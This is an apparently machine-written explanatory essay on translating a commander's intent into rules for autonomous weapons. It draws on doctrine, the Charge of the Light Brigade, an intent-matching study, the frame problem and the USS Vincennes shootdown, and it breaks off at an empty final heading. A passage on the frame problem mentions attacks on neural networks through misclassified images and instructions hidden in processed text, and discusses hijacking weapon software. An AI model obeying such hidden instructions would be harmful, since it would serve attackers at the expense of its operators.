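# Translating a commander's intent into machine-executable rules for autonomous weapons

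## What an order leaves unsaid and what a machine rule must say

Translating a commander's intent into machine-executable rules means turning the purpose of a military order into conditions that a weapon's software can check against data from its own sensors. The problem involves military doctrine, software engineering and some philosophy of language. Armies have long relied on officers to work out what an order is for when circumstances change and its wording no longer fits. They can't rely on a weapon that picks its own targets to do the same unless someone has put the purpose, or a workable substitute for it, into the software before the fighting starts.

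### Orders, intent and rules of engagement

A US Army order has five paragraphs, which cover the situation, the mission, its execution, supply, and command and communications. The commander's intent is a short statement within the order. The Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as the purpose of the operation and the end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. The statement may also list key tasks, which the force as a whole must complete to reach that end state. Subordinates use it to produce the result the commander wants when the plan has stopped working and no new orders arrive. The manual warns that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, since soldiers two levels of command down should be able to remember it.

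Armies differ somewhat on what a statement of commander's intent should contain. Australian doctrine, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes as its basis, adds the commander's method to the purpose and end state. Practice varies more than doctrine does. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, cites a collection of 97 real intent statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words and often did not follow the official guidance on content and structure. Anyone translating such statements for a machine therefore cannot rely on a consistent format.

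Intent matters most under mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The approach began in Prussia, where reformers came to think, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German drill regulation of 1888 made the idea doctrine under the name *Auftragstaktik*. Most Western armies now say they follow some version of it. The US Army's version is fairly strong, in that subordinates have a duty to act on the intent when their orders no longer fit the situation, and are expected to depart from those orders if they cannot reach their commander.

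One of the manual's examples is Sicily in July 1943. About 3,400 American paratroopers were to form a buffer ahead of a seaborne landing, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever was near them, tore down communication lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed patrols. German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the true figure. A machine rule that depended on the planned drop zones would not have applied to their situation.

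Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where, against whom and how force may be used. For a platoon holding a bridge, "Hold the bridge from 0400" is the task, and "Keep the crossing usable so that the brigade can cross on Thursday" is the intent behind it. "Do not fire on people who show no weapon and no hostile act" is a rule of engagement, and it applies whatever the task is. Rules of engagement already have roughly the form "if X then Y", which makes them look like the easiest of these to put into code, though most of the difficulty is in the condition, X. According to research Holder cites, rules of this form let army teams work together without talking, since each member knows what the others will do when X happens.

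The manual also tells officers never to repeat in a mission order what standing procedures cover or what the force commonly understands. That is sensible when the readers are human, but a programmer has to find the omitted material elsewhere and write it down.

### Inside an autonomous weapon

A US Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this as the standard view and note that it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. In September 2026 the 128 states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on the basic elements of a definition for lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). Lundgren and Wood find that the agreed wording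 largely follows the American definition but adds loss of life. The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, makes clear that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has set its target parameters, which is the step that translates the commander's intent into rules for the machine.

Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The 2017 doctrine containing that definition also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under the American definition, a weapon can be fully autonomous without understanding intent.

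Such a weapon instead has a chain of processing steps. Suppose one is guarding the bridge and a vehicle comes down the road. A radar sends out radio energy and measures what returns. Software infers from a concentrated echo that an object is there and opens a track, which is a stored record with a number, a position and a speed. *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) calls such equipment an object-inferencing sensor, in contrast to a video camera that only shows a person the scene, and notes that the inferences can be wrong. The software then labels the track because the object's size, speed or heat pattern resembles something in a library or in its training data. The track and label together form the internal representation, which is the data inside the machine that represent something outside it. A rule applies only after these steps. It tests a condition on the stored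 data and, if the condition holds, triggers or blocks an action.

```
IF track.label == "hostile_vehicle" AND track.position INSIDE bridge_zone THEN engage(track)
```

This is a machine-executable rule. `bridge_zone` is a list of map coordinates, and `"hostile_vehicle"` is a value that other software has already written into a field. Nothing in the line refers to Thursday's crossing. The commander cares whether somebody is about to take the bridge, but no sensor measures that. So the programmer picks a proxy, a measurable feature to use in its place, perhaps the heat signature of a tracked vehicle inside a polygon on the map. The proxy may work well while only the enemy has tracked vehicles nearby, but badly when a family arrives on a crawler tractor.

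Instead of writing rules, a designer could try training a network on examples of lawful and unlawful engagements. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, an essay from the US military academy at West Point, takes this option seriously but is wary of it. A machine trained this way would learn something close to "never target civilians", but nobody could be confident how close. Schieman also argued that trained networks cope badly with even small shifts in their data. That criticism dates from the early days of ChatGPT and has lost some of its force since, while the concern about what exactly a network has learned has held up better.

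### Intent and intentionality

Intent and intentionality mean different things. A commander's intent is a purpose, while intentionality is the philosophers' word for the property by which a thought or a symbol is about something. A soldier's belief that the bridge is intact has intentionality because it is about the bridge, even though the belief is not an aim.

The best-known argument about intentionality in machines is John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook in English. When cards with Chinese symbols come in through a slot, he looks up the shapes and passes out the cards the book prescribes. His answers may be perfect, but he understands none of them. Hew applies the story to human commanders who work from symbols on a display. Hew's example of purely syntactic processing is a rule that sets a flag to "true"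 when a certain symbol moves inside a circle, and the bridge rule has the same form.

A weapon designer has to deal with grounding, the connection that makes an internal representation stand for the right thing in the world, but can probably ignore the old dispute over whether a computer could ever have intentionality of its own. The bridge rule serves the commander's purpose only if `"hostile_vehicle"` picks out hostile vehicles and `bridge_zone` encloses the right bridge. If the symbols are not themselves about those things, something else has to connect them, such as a calibrated radar, surveyed coordinates and a classifier that engineers have tested on the traffic likely to turn up. Hew similarly argues that human commanders must be able to confirm that a sensor is working and that trials or modelling have cleared it for the conditions of the day.

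Good grounding doesn't ensure that a rule serves the commander's purpose. A weapon could identify every vehicle correctly but, because its rule was badly chosen, wreck the bridge while stopping them.

### "Hold the bridge"

A programmer has to settle what an order's words mean before writing any logic. "Hold" could require the platoon to keep possession of the bridge, to stop the enemy crossing it, or to keep it standing. A sergeant usually settles on the right reading without noticing that there was a choice, but a programmer has to choose explicitly because the readings lead to different rules. One rule tests for vehicles on the far approach, another for people fixing explosives to the piers. Legal terms are even harder to translate. Schieman gives the example of the duty in the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions to take "all reasonable precautions" for civilians in operations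 at sea or in the air. The resulting rule could forbid a great deal or very little, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is set. Sensors can't measure reasonableness, so somebody has to replace the word with a threshold, and that person is then making the commander's or the lawyer's judgment.

An instruction also depends on its context, which is whatever a reader needs beyond its words to know what it requires, including the instructions around it. A platoon told to "hold the bridge" must not blow it up to keep it from the enemy if another paragraph of the order has the brigade crossing on Thursday. If the higher commander only wants to delay the enemy for a day, blowing it up may be the platoon's best option. Holder concludes that an intent statement alone is not enough for people and will not be enough for robots on most tasks. Hepworth and colleagues reach a similar conclusion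 using a table that rates how far machines can meet the principles of mission command. Risk acceptance gets a "yes" and mutual trust a "no", while intent, orders and initiative get "yes and no". They explain that simple tasks connect clearly to orders, while broad missions bring implied actions that depend on a wider understanding.

Stating the commander's priorities may be a partial remedy. In an experiment that Holder describes, intent statements that set out priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost, gave people a better shared interpretation and left them more adaptable than statements that prescribed a particular course of action. Priorities are also easier to encode than a sense of the situation. But the subjects were human and brought a good deal of unstated context of their own.

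Nested conditionals, which are conditions placed inside other conditions, make trouble even when every word is clear. Schieman gives a domestic example: a father who tells his son not to hit people means something nearer to "never, unless they are physically harming you", and finds on reflection that he cannot list all the exceptions. At the bridge the order might run: stop every vehicle, except ambulances, unless they are carrying fighters, except where the fighters are wounded. Write A for "is an ambulance", F for "is carrying fighters" and W for "the fighters aboard are all wounded". If the last exception belongs to the one just before it, the rule is:

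```
stop = (not A) or (F and not W)
```

A programmer who hangs the last exception on the whole order instead gets:

```
stop = ((not A) or F) and not W
```

The two versions always agree on ambulances but differ on an ordinary truck full of wounded fighters, which the first version stops and the second lets through. A test that used only ambulances would never reveal the difference. A sentry who cannot see into an ambulance walks over and looks, but software has to assign some value to "unknown". If it counts unknown as "no fighters", every closed ambulance passes. If it counts unknown as "unwounded fighters", it stops closed ambulances, by firing on them if the weapon at the bridge is a gun, and the exemption for ambulances protects hardly anyone.

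### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which shows that the specification captures what the commander meant.

Proving that software meets its specification does not show that the specification captures the commander's intent. An engineer might prove, for every possible input, that the bridge software never fires at a track whose recorded position is outside `bridge_zone`. That proof would not show whether the coordinates enclose the right bridge, or whether the brigade needs that bridge standing on Thursday. Conversely, a commander can agree with every line of a specification and still get a weapon that violates it because a programmer typed `OR` instead of `AND`.

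Validation is the harder of the two to test, because the system must be compared with a purpose that is mostly unwritten. Watching the system run may not help much. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) considers an AI system that reorders priorities across several levels of command as the situation changes. A reordering based on new intelligence produces the same output as one based on a misreading of the commander's intent, so the commander cannot tell from the output which assumptions are behind it. Either one also creates new tasks for the units below. To tell them apart, a tester would need a record of the data and the rule behind each change, and would then have to ask the commander whether the change served the purpose.

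## How officers read orders: the Light Brigade in 1854 and a battalion experiment

At Balaclava, on 25 October 1854, a British cavalry general acted on a written order from his commander-in-chief and sent about 676 horsemen down a valley with Russian artillery at the far end and on both flanks. The two men then disagreed, in writing, about what the order had meant. Both were senior officers reading the same few lines of English, so their disagreement shows how much an order can leave to context.

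Lord Raglan commanded the British army in the Crimea. Lord Lucan commanded its cavalry division, and Lord Cardigan led the Light Brigade within that division.

### The third and fourth orders

That morning Russian infantry had captured several redoubts, or small earthwork forts, and the British naval guns inside them. The redoubts stood along the Causeway Heights, a low ridge that splits the plain above Balaclava into a north valley and a south valley. Raglan was watching from a much higher ridge behind his cavalry. He sent Lucan four orders during the morning, and the third and fourth caused the trouble.

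Lucan read the third order to the House of Lords in March 1855, and Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava* records the text he read. The cavalry were to "advance and take advantage of any opportunity to recover the heights", with infantry in support. Lucan mounted his men, moved them forward and waited for the infantry, who were slow to arrive. He estimated that thirty to forty minutes passed.

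Raglan was growing impatient when his staff noticed the Russians bringing horses and lasso tackle up to the redoubts, apparently to haul off the captured guns. He then dictated the fourth order. It told the cavalry to move quickly "to the front", go after the enemy and try to stop them "carrying away the guns". It added that a troop of horse artillery might go with them, that French cavalry was on their left, and that the order was immediate. General Airey, the quartermaster general, signed it, and Captain Louis Nolan galloped down with it.

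The historian Saul David, in *The Charge of the Light Brigade* (2016), describes visiting the positions of Raglan and Lucan. From Raglan's ridge, David had a panoramic view of the battlefield, and the Causeway Heights looked like little more than a slight rise. Lucan received the order on a knoll between the two valleys, where rising ground would have hidden the captured redoubts from him. A history excerpted on The Victorian Web puts him six hundred feet below Raglan. According to the National Army Museum, the cavalry commanders could see only a Russian battery at the end of a heavily defended valley.

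Lucan asked Nolan where to attack and what to do, since neither enemy nor guns were in sight. Nolan pointed and replied, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns," according to the account Lucan wrote five weeks later, which Hansard prints. Lucan took him to mean the far end of the north valley and ordered Cardigan to advance. Soon after the start, Nolan rode out ahead of the line, shouting and waving his sword, and was killed by a shell. Nobody knows why he rode out, though he may have seen that the brigade was heading for the wrong guns. David puts the brigade's losses at 107 killed, 187 wounded and 50 missing.

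### Which guns?

Raglan meant the British guns in the redoubts. The museum and David agree on that, and by March 1855 Lucan did too. He told the Lords that Raglan and several others had wrongly believed the Russians were removing the guns from redoubts 1, 2 and 3, when nobody moved them all day. He also said that Nolan had pointed in the direction the Russians would have taken them. If Lucan already thought this on the day of the charge, he had the right guns in mind but was wrong about where they were. He may equally have worked this out over the winter.

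Raglan gave his own account in a letter of 16 December 1854, seven weeks after the battle. Hansard also prints this letter. He wrote that Lucan had paid so little attention to the third order that it never occurred to Lucan to connect the fourth with it. On that reading, the cavalry were still supposed to be recovering the heights, and "the guns" were the ones on those heights. Raglan also pointed out that the word "attack" did not appear in the note.

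Lucan rejected this. He said he had received four distinct orders, and he defied anybody to trace a connection between the last two. He had some evidence. Airey had signed both orders but did not mention a link when he came to Lucan's tent two days after the battle. Raglan did not mention one either on the evening of the battle, when he told Lucan that a lieutenant general should have used his discretion. This is Lucan's report of private conversations, and Raglan was still in the Crimea and could not answer it. But Lucan also reported that Raglan complained that evening about his not having moved far enough forward earlier, so the third order was on Raglan's mind well before the December letter. Raglan probably did think of the two orders as one instruction, because he was watching guns on the heights that he had just told Lucan to recover, but he left the connection out of the note.

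People disagree about who was to blame. Sir George Cathcart, who commanded an infantry division there, wrote to his wife that the fault lay with those who gave the orders, "for ordering the impossible". Lord George Paget, a cavalry officer whose remarks The Victorian Web reprints, called Nolan the "chief cause" but also blamed Lucan and the decision to send an officer who did not know Raglan's views. David blames Raglan, Lucan and Nolan, and Nolan most of all if, as seems likely, he added the word "attack" on his own authority.

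Lucan told the House of Lords that the Queen's Regulations required him to obey an aide-de-camp as if the general had spoken in person. Lord Hardinge, the head of the army in London, answered that Lucan should have followed the written order and ignored what Nolan said. Different documents on rules of engagement can also give conflicting instructions.

Lucan and Raglan both maintained that the written order was clear. Raglan found nothing in it that required such an attack, while Lucan called it so distinct that he had to obey. Each had filled in the missing parts from what he could see, then treated them as part of the text.

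### What the fourth order left to its reader

The definite article in "the guns" implies that the reader already knows which guns, but the third order mentions heights and infantry and no guns. A reader who put the two notes side by side would still have had to remember from that morning that the heights had redoubts with guns in them, and infer that these were the guns meant. Linguists call this kind of inference bridging. So even an officer who followed Raglan's advice to read the orders together needed knowledge that neither order contains.

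"The front" depends on where someone is standing and which way he faces. It could mean straight ahead of the cavalry as they were drawn up, or towards the enemy's line as Raglan saw it from his ridge. Holder's review for the US Army Research Laboratory ranks the things a robot might have to infer from a spoken instruction, and puts such ambiguous references at level two of seven, just above basic commands. In Holder's example, a robot told to go behind a parked car must work out which car is meant, and from whose point of view "behind" is judged. Holder suggests that the robot could use the speaker's gaze or gestures to decide, though by Lucan's account Nolan pointed to the wrong end of the battlefield.

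Other parts of the order relied on implicature, which is what a speaker means without saying it. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a set of maxims to explain how hearers work this out, and Holder expects any robot that takes spoken orders to apply them. A hearer assumes that the speaker mentions things for a reason, gives neither too much information nor too little, says only what he has grounds to believe, and tries to avoid ambiguity. These assumptions work well until speaker and hearer have different ideas of why something was mentioned. Lucan took the statement "French cavalry is on your left" to announce a joint operation, in which hanging back would leave the French to take the worst of the fighting. Raglan seems to have meant it as a suggestion, since he afterwards complained that Lucan had not invited the French to help. The order also said that horse artillery "may" accompany the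 cavalry. Lucan treated this as permission and left the artillery behind, and Raglan counted this against him.

Readers of the order differed most over whether it called for an attack. Lucan asked the House of Lords whether his men were supposed to reach the enemy and then halt with their hands in their pockets. David thinks Raglan wanted a show of force that would hurry the Russians into abandoning the guns. The wording fits either reading, but it does count against the target Lucan chose, because it refers to guns being carried away and the battery at the end of the valley was in position and ready to fire.

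### The same orders as stored records

Suppose that software stores each order as a separate record with fixed fields.

| Field | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| unit | cavalry | cavalry |
| action | advance | advance rapidly |
| place | heights | (empty) |
| direction | (empty) | front |
| object | (empty) | guns |
| timing | at any opportunity | at once |
| support | infantry | horse artillery, optional |

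The first thing lost when the orders become records is the link between them. If the newest record replaces the previous one, the cavalry have a direction but no place to go. A programmer could instead let empty fields inherit their values from the previous order. This fills in "heights", as Raglan wanted, but it omits the infantry because the support field in order 4 already has an entry. If the software adds the old support to the new, the cavalry may keep waiting for the infantry, which Raglan was trying to stop. The right result keeps the heights and removes the wait. No general rule for old fields can determine this, because it depends on why Raglan sent the fourth order, and the record has no field for that.

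Next, the software has to turn "front" into a compass bearing. The obvious choice is the direction the unit is facing, which for the Light Brigade was down the north valley. Once the bearing is entered, nothing in the record shows that the order could have meant anything else.

Then the software looks up "guns" among the objects that the unit's own sensors have found. From Raglan's ridge, the list would include both the guns in the redoubts and the Russian battery, and the two matches might trigger a request for clarification. From Lucan's knoll, the list includes only the battery, so the software treats the single match as success and continues. The phrase "carrying away" should have ruled the battery out, but the table has no field for what the enemy is doing to the object.

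Punctuation can also move a fact from one field to another. In the original of the third order, which Lucan held up in the House, a full stop follows "ordered", and "Advance on two fronts" begins a new sentence addressed to the cavalry. Raglan's copy lacks the full stop, so the infantry are to advance on two fronts. Lucan conceded that the error might have been in the copy he had sent Raglan. In the imaginary bridge example, a programmer who attaches an exception to the wrong part of an order also puts a fact in the wrong field.

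Some of the context was never written down. According to Lucan, Airey told him that he had given Nolan the instructions by word of mouth and wrote them down only as Nolan was turning his horse to leave. The note supplemented a conversation that nobody could recover from it. The table, however, would have excluded Nolan's "attack" and his tone of voice, and in that respect a stored record would have served Raglan better than his messenger did.

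A short addition, such as a field reading "continues order 3" or the coordinates of the redoubts, would have settled which guns Raglan meant. David similarly says that Raglan should have mentioned the heights. But the sender has to notice what the recipient is missing, and Raglan, who could see the guns and the heights together, may never have realised that the note failed to connect them. Some writers object to commanding machines in natural language at all, partly because of such gaps.

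### Sixteen company commanders

Balaclava may have been an unusual case, caused by a hurried note and a messenger who despised the man he was addressing. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer working on a doctorate at Ohio State University, tested how well officers understood each other's intent in calmer conditions.

Four active-duty battalions took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders. They knew only that the exercise was practice in developing orders.

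Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, events had blocked the company's assigned task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company to do. The company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commander compared their answers with his own. Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes.

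The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers (53 per cent) as matching their intent. Shattuck discounted six of those. In three, the company commander had reached the expected decision by misinterpreting the information he had. In the other three, the decision was substantially different from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That leaves 11 of 32 (34 per cent). Holder's review gives the same counts but reports the rates as 52 and 32 per cent. The stricter count supports the usual summary that subordinates matched their commander's intent about a third of the time.

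Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander showed no clear advantage, though time served ranged from a week to 21 months. The successful officers first established where friendly and enemy forces were, referred back to the intent statement and standing procedures, and said they would have to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally did not mention the intent statement. A few put off acting until they had more information. Some ignored facts in the report, or kept to their assigned mission after an event nearby had put the battalion's larger goal at risk. In some cases battalion and company commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

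The study is small, with 32 episodes from only 16 officers, so the true rate could easily be a quarter or a half. The measure is also strict, because a company commander who understood the purpose but chose a different, sensible way to serve it could still count as a mismatch. Shattuck chose situations in which the plan no longer fit, so his figures do not describe routine orders, though armies write intent statements for exactly such situations.

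Even with these limits, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that humans simply understand orders. The professional officers had two weeks of preparation and were not under fire, yet their own commanders rejected nearly half of their answers. A machine that matched its commander's intent half the time would not clearly do worse than a company commander. It might still be more dangerous, because sixteen copies of one program given the same report are likely to make the same mistake, unlike sixteen officers.

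### What soldiers need besides the intent statement

Holder's review describes what supplies the missing information when people do succeed. Some of it is in the rest of the order, above all in the concept of operations, where the commander explains how all the forces will work together. Holder also cites a RAND Corporation list of what an ideal statement of a commander's vision would contain. Besides expected items such as the terrain and the enemy's aims, the list includes signs that the plan is failing and a fallback if it does. Such signs might have helped Shattuck's officers who clung to their assigned mission. RAND's researchers found that complete statements of this kind hardly exist in practice.

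Holder draws on Canadian research that separates explicit intent, which is stated in orders and procedures, from implicit intent, the unwritten expectations and values that people absorb from training and shared experience. The less of this background a team shares, the more its commander has to spell out. Soldiers also check that they have understood their orders. A subordinate gives a backbrief, explaining the plan in his own words so that the commander can hear what he has misunderstood, and units rehearse together or walk the ground. Lucan asked a question and got an insolent answer. To give Raglan a backbrief, he would have had to ride up the ridge while, he believed, the Russians took the guns.

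Holder recommended in 2017 that any background a robot needed be turned into explicit rules, since no machine that could use much implicit knowledge was foreseeable in the near term. That forecast predates large language models, whose training text includes a good deal of doctrine and military history. Holder had already asked whether a machine that read such accounts would gain what soldiers gain by living through them, which is still a fair question. The review also warns that a robot is not worth having if its operator has to spend too long preparing it.

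### The frame problem

An officer who keeps the heights as the objective from Raglan's third order but drops the wait for infantry has solved a small instance of the frame problem. In artificial intelligence, this is the difficulty of getting a program to tell which facts stay unchanged when something happens and which facts matter to the task. Logicians have had workable methods for tracking unchanged facts for decades, but determining which facts are relevant is harder. Klincewicz (2015) applies this second part of the problem to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*.

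Klincewicz explains it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb blows up the robot and the battery. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working out that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can recognise irrelevant consequences, but the bomb goes off while it is identifying them one by one.

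Klincewicz criticizes the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for software that checks each use of force against the laws of war. The weapon must work out which consequences of firing are relevant. It has to check enough of them to avoid acting rashly, like the robot that forgot the bomb, but if it tries to check them all it will never act. It must also represent the hospital and the convoy correctly, which is the grounding problem. Klincewicz argues that software able to do both would be enormously complex. Complex programs contain more bugs, and some bugs let an attacker take control. Weapons sophisticated enough to behave ethically would therefore be especially easy to hijack, which Klincewicz considers a worse danger than the misconduct by human soldiers that the weapons were meant to prevent.

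The early part of the argument is dated. Klincewicz set machine learning aside, and present-day language models can usually identify the bomb on the wagon, or its equivalent in a new version of the story, without first considering the walls. That does not make them reliable in battle, but judging relevance no longer seems to require a vast collection of hand-written search routines. The link from complexity to bugs is also weaker. The research Klincewicz cites for it dates from 1990 and concerns conventional programs. In a trained network, most of the complexity is in numerical weights, and the code that runs them can be fairly short. Attackers have found other ways to exploit these systems, such as images that a network misclassifies and instructions hidden in text it processes. The conclusion could therefore well be right, for reasons Klincewicz did not give.

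Klincewicz's argument also proves too much, because if no computer system is safe from intrusion, the worry applies equally to crewed aircraft and to the networks that carry human orders. One of the examples, militants in Iraq recording the video from Predator drones, involved unencrypted broadcasts, not complex software. A designer can also put a small program, simple enough to prove correct, between the complicated software and the trigger. An attacker who took over the complicated software could then fire only where the small program allowed it. The attacker could still do some damage, because a program that simple can check coordinates but can't judge whether a shot makes sense. Klincewicz concedes in a note that asking whether hijacked weapons would be worse than badly behaved soldiers takes a quantitative assessment of risk for granted.

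Shattuck's results cast doubt on Klincewicz's claim that human soldiers "at least know when to stop thinking". Some of the company commanders waited for more information instead of deciding, like the robots that never finished deducing. Others left out facts in the report, like the robot that overlooked the bomb. People solve the frame problem often enough to run armies, but not reliably enough to make a machine's failures at it different in kind from theirs.

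Klincewicz considers one defence that would work against hijacking, which is cutting off all communication with the weapon after launch. Such a weapon would be useful mainly in stable, predictable environments such as open desert or water. Its commander could not send it corrections, so any information it needed about the purpose of its orders would have to be on board at launch.

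## USS Vincennes, 1988: symbols that pointed to the wrong aircraft

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Unlike the two officers at Balaclava, who disagreed over the words of an order, the crew of the *Vincennes* knew that their orders required them above all to defend the ship, but they attached some of their data to the wrong aircraft.

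The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles and can track several hundred contacts at once. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short account by the director of the Navy's history office, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and had crossed into Iranian waters to reach them. The airliner took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and climbed towards the ship inside a civilian air corridor. The crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. They mistook the airliner for one of these and warned it by radio, but got no answer. Seven minutes after take-off, when the airliner was about ten nautical miles away, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles.

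Hew, an Australian defence scientist, picks out two moments in those seven minutes when the crew handled a symbol correctly but lost track of what it stood for.

### A reply from the wrong place

An Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) set sends out a coded radio signal, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply with codes. Civil aircraft reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus replied in Mode III throughout its flight and had no equipment for Mode II. But at 10:20 a Mode II reply appeared on the *Vincennes*, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the airliner's symbol on the large screen in front of the captain.

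The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), offers an explanation. The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF indicator read replies only from a limited area, which he had to move by hand. The area stayed over the airfield while the symbol moved towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have reached the ship. Another operator challenged the airliner again and got only the civil code, but he stayed convinced it was an F-14.

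The investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, proposed this explanation themselves, though they could not say which aircraft had replied. Hew therefore undersells it by describing it as plausible speculation that nobody officially confirmed.

The radar had produced a symbol for an inbound aircraft, and the IFF set had produced one for an Iranian military aircraft. The two symbols appeared together on the equipment, so the crew combined them and concluded that an Iranian military aircraft was inbound. By then the airliner was more than ten miles from the airfield.

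### Track 4474

The other mistake involved the track number the crew used for the airliner. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers, gives the most detailed account. Ships in a group share their radar tracks over a data link, and each ship numbers its tracks from its own block. The *Vincennes* labelled the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone.

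A destroyer in the Gulf of Oman then happened to assign the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft. When the British ship HMS *Manchester* joined the data link, the A-6 appeared in the *Vincennes*'s own track files under that number. At about this time, with the airliner some 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator could have selected the airliner's symbol with the cursor, but somebody typed 4474 instead. The reply was that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, when the airliner was in fact climbing at about 360 knots.

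Hew compares the number to a dangling pointer. A pointer is a stored address that tells a program where in memory to find some data. If the program releases that piece of memory and puts something else there, any old copy of the address is left dangling. A program that follows it seldom crashes at once. It gets well-formed data about the wrong thing and carries on, which makes the fault hard to find. In outline:

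```
contact = 4474            # the captain's number for the airliner
tracks[4131] = airliner   # Aegis merges two ships' reports
tracks[4474] = navy_jet   # the old number goes to another aircraft
report(tracks[contact])   # data on the navy jet
```

Reusing the track number caused the error. If 4474 had stayed unassigned, the lookup would have returned nothing, and somebody would presumably have asked which aircraft the captain meant. Aegis had a safer identifier. According to Dotterway, it gave each contact an internal storage number, and the airliner's stayed the same from detection to impact, but operators could not see it.

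The evidence for this second mix-up is too weak to treat it as settled, as Cox's history does. The account of the captain's question comes from Rogers himself, who had an obvious interest in the explanation. But the official timeline does record that one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, which is far too fast for the Airbus but close to the other aircraft's speed. The US Department of Defense investigators decided that no crossover of tracks had occurred on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding doesn't rule out this mix-up, because Rogers says he used the number 4474.

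But a single five-second lookup can't explain everything. One operator repeatedly called out falling altitudes in the last minute, and the investigators thought he might have read out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Several of the crew remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell after the missiles hit. Dotterway plotted the crew's recollections against the ship's data and found the pattern too consistent for stress to be the main cause. The causes probably combined, with one report about the wrong aircraft reinforcing what tired and frightened people already expected.

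### The Chinese Room and the grounding of symbols

Hew interprets both mistakes through the Chinese Room, Searle's thought experiment about the man with the rulebook. Searle aimed it at programs like those written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories left out. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story. Searle called that view strong AI, as opposed to weak AI, which treats programs only as tools for studying the mind.

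Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines running a program by hand. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the shapes in one batch to the shapes in another. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes back answers. They also ask him about stories in English. To them, his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones, but he understands only the English. He has everything the program has, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding or for intentionality, the property of being about something.

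Searle allows that artefacts have intentionality in one sense, because people extend their own to the tools they use. On that view, the number 4474 was about the airliner only because the crew used it that way. Once the software began using it for the A-6, the crew and the software were using the same number for different aircraft, and no one could tell this from the number alone.

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's argument into the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols in a system can connect to what they stand for and not just to other symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up words for ever without learning what any of them means. In *Vector Grounding?*, an online exchange, Harnad argues that a speaker must be able to recognise and handle the things that some words refer to, and that other words can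 then get their meaning from those. Language models have not changed his mind. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he denies that ChatGPT understands anything, but admits that nobody understands how it can do what it does.

By Harnad's standard, the airliner's radar track was fairly well grounded, since it depended on energy reflected by the aircraft itself. The label "F-14" was not, because it came from a radio reply sent by some other machine.

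### Turning meaning into symbols and back

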